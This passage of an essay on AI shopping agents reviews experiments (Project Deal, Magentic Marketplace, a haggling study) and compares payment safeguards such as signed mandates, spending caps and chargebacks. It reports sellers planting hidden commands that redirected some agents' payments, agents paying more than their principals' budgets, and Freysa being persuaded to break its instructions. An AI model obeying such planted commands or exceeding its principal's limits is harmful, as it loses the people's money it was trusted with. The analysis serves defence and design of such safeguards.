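Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when the company let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, with $100 each to spend, then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system without going back to their principals for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants exchanged the goods. One participant received a second copy of a snowboard he already owned, but participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

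Three more markets ran alongside the real one, and in two of them each person was randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. The average price was about $20, so a buyer using Haiku paid roughly 12% extra. But people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who tried both preferred their results with Haiku.

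On a $50 purchase, 12% is $6, or sixty times the expected loss from failure in the example. Spending more on a better agent would have saved that $6, but reviewing each deal would not have, because people who saw the deals thought they were fine. The sample was small. The traders were also colleagues with little reason to deceive each other, so the gap could well be larger against a professional seller.

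*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an AI agent. With an ideal search tool, the best customer agents came close to the best possible result. But every model favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. The researchers calculated that responding first was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as responding late. More search results often led to worse outcomes. When customers' agents got 100 results instead of three, the value they obtained fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

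Some businesses in the market also cheated by putting false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or hidden commands in their descriptions. The hidden commands often redirected every payment by GPT-4o and two smaller models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of the tricks. Yet Sonnet 4.5 was among the worst at waiting for a second offer, so an agent that resists deception can still accept an offer too soon. A principal can fix this without any review by forbidding her agent to accept anything until it has three offers or an hour has passed.

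Some agents also broke their principals' explicit limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including cars and houses, with five budget levels. Buyers sometimes agreed to pay more than their budgets, or even more than the retail price, and sellers sometimes accepted less than the goods had cost them. Buyers with generous budgets gave in sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products. So a principal should set a limit close to what she expects to pay, even if she could afford more.

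AI companies have released more capable models since these experiments, but better models won't remove the gap between agents if the other side upgrades too. Refunds also do little to help a customer who got a bad deal. A customer can dispute a charge for shoes that never arrived, but not one for shoes that cost $6 too much, so *k* is close to zero for such losses.

### Putting the limits outside the agent

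Freysa's organizers and the owners of the vending machine relied mainly on instructions. Payment firms are building limits that the agent cannot change, even if someone persuades it to try.

A signed mandate states what an agent may buy and carries the principal's cryptographic signature. Bansal and colleagues note that Google developed a protocol for such mandates with over 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal. In the version launched in 2025, a customer who is present signs the exact basket, while one who is away signs conditions in advance, such as a type of product and a maximum price. Sellers and banks can check the signature before accepting payment.

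A mandate proves what the principal authorized, but it can't prove that nobody fooled the agent. If Alice signs for running shoes at up to $120 and a seller talks her agent into paying $119 for a pair worth $40, the purchase is within her terms, and her signature may even make it harder for her to complain.

| Design | What it does | Who bears a bad payment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate | Blocks purchases outside the signed terms | The principal within the terms, and normally whoever accepted the payment outside them |
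| Spending limit | Caps the loss | The principal, up to the cap |
| Delay | Lets the principal cancel before the money moves | The principal if she doesn't look, while the seller bears the cost of waiting |
| Chargeback | Reverses a card payment after a dispute | Usually the seller if the dispute succeeds, and otherwise the principal |
| Final payment, such as most stablecoin transfers | Nothing | The principal |

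These designs work best together. A limit of $50 per purchase does little if the agent can make twenty purchases in a minute, so the agent also needs a daily limit. A one-day delay on payments to unfamiliar sellers would stop many frauds and barely inconvenience someone buying a sofa, but it would make an agent useless for buying concert tickets.

Chargebacks are the main reason to think that *k* might be as high as 80% for household purchases, but they are poorly suited to purchases by agents. American law limits a customer's liability for unauthorized use of her credit card to $50. But a customer who gave her agent the card did authorize it to buy things, and a seller will argue that this covers the disputed purchase. If a customer gives another person access to her debit card, the rules treat that person's payments as authorized until she tells the bank otherwise. The drafters had relatives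 and employees in mind, and the rules don't clearly settle who is liable when a stranger's message takes over a program. Until a court or regulator settles this, a careful principal should assume that she can recover money for goods that never came, but perhaps not for goods that her agent should not have bought.

### Why sellers want agents to be bound

If a principal could hold others to its agent's good deals and disown the bad ones, as would suit it best, sellers would soon refuse to deal with the agent or charge more. Suppose a seller earns $10 on a $50 order but loses the $40 it spent on the goods if the buyer disowns the order after delivery. The trade is worth making only if fewer than one buyer in five does this. For a seller who earns $1 on the same order, the limit is one in fifty, so the sellers with the lowest prices would be the first to turn agents away.

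Sellers who stay will pass on the cost. If 1% of $50 purchases go wrong and the seller refunds 80% of each loss, the refunds cost an average of 40 cents per purchase, and prices will eventually rise to cover that. The buyer then bears the full expected loss of 50 cents instead of 10. She should still bind herself, because she saves $1. In the $50,000 contract the expected loss becomes $500 instead of $400. Refunds from honest sellers only shift losses, but refunds do reduce losses when the seller fooled the agent, because they take away what he hoped to gain.

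It therefore makes sense to treat sellers differently according to what they knew. A principal could promise to honor every purchase her agent makes within its mandate unless the seller manipulated the agent or plainly knew that something had gone wrong. An honest seller loses nothing by accepting this exception, which resembles UNCITRAL's optional article.

Being bound can also help the principal bargain, as it helped Schelling's house buyer. Suppose a buyer values a machine at $50,000 and the seller would accept anything over $30,000. The buyer sends an agent that cannot pay more than $35,000. If the seller believes this, it will accept $35,000, because the alternative is no sale.

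The seller has good reason to doubt that the buyer's limit is final, because if the seller refuses, the buyer would rather raise it to $45,000 than lose a machine worth $50,000 to him. People can show others one contract with their agent and secretly replace it with another. *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), by the economist Michael Katz, showed that in the simplest cases an agent whose real contract nobody else can see provides no commitment, and the bargaining ends as it would have if the principals had met in person. Katz also found exceptions, but the simple result fits software well, because an owner can rewrite an agent's instructions in seconds and show the other side the old ones.

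Some evidence suggests that delegation can commit people when they can't intervene. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants handed their decisions in a group game to an agent before play began. Because they could not change course, they could not react in anger to what others did, and groups benefited. But the gains were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. Many would presumably take back control if they could, and the other players would have to take that into account.

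Even if the buyer cannot change the $35,000 limit, the seller may try to talk an AI agent out of it, a problem Katz's agents did not face. Freysa's instructions were public and players could not edit them, but a player still got Freysa to break them. A limit set only in an agent's instructions therefore gives the seller two reasons to hold out, since either the buyer or the agent might give way.

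A limit in the payment system avoids both problems if the seller can check it and the buyer can't quietly raise it during the talks. A visible limit of $35,000 gets the buyer a cheap machine, but if he sets it at $50,000, the most he would pay, the seller will know exactly how much to ask for. If he isn't prepared to lose the sale, he should keep his maximum private and show the seller only that the agent has authority to pay the price it is offering.
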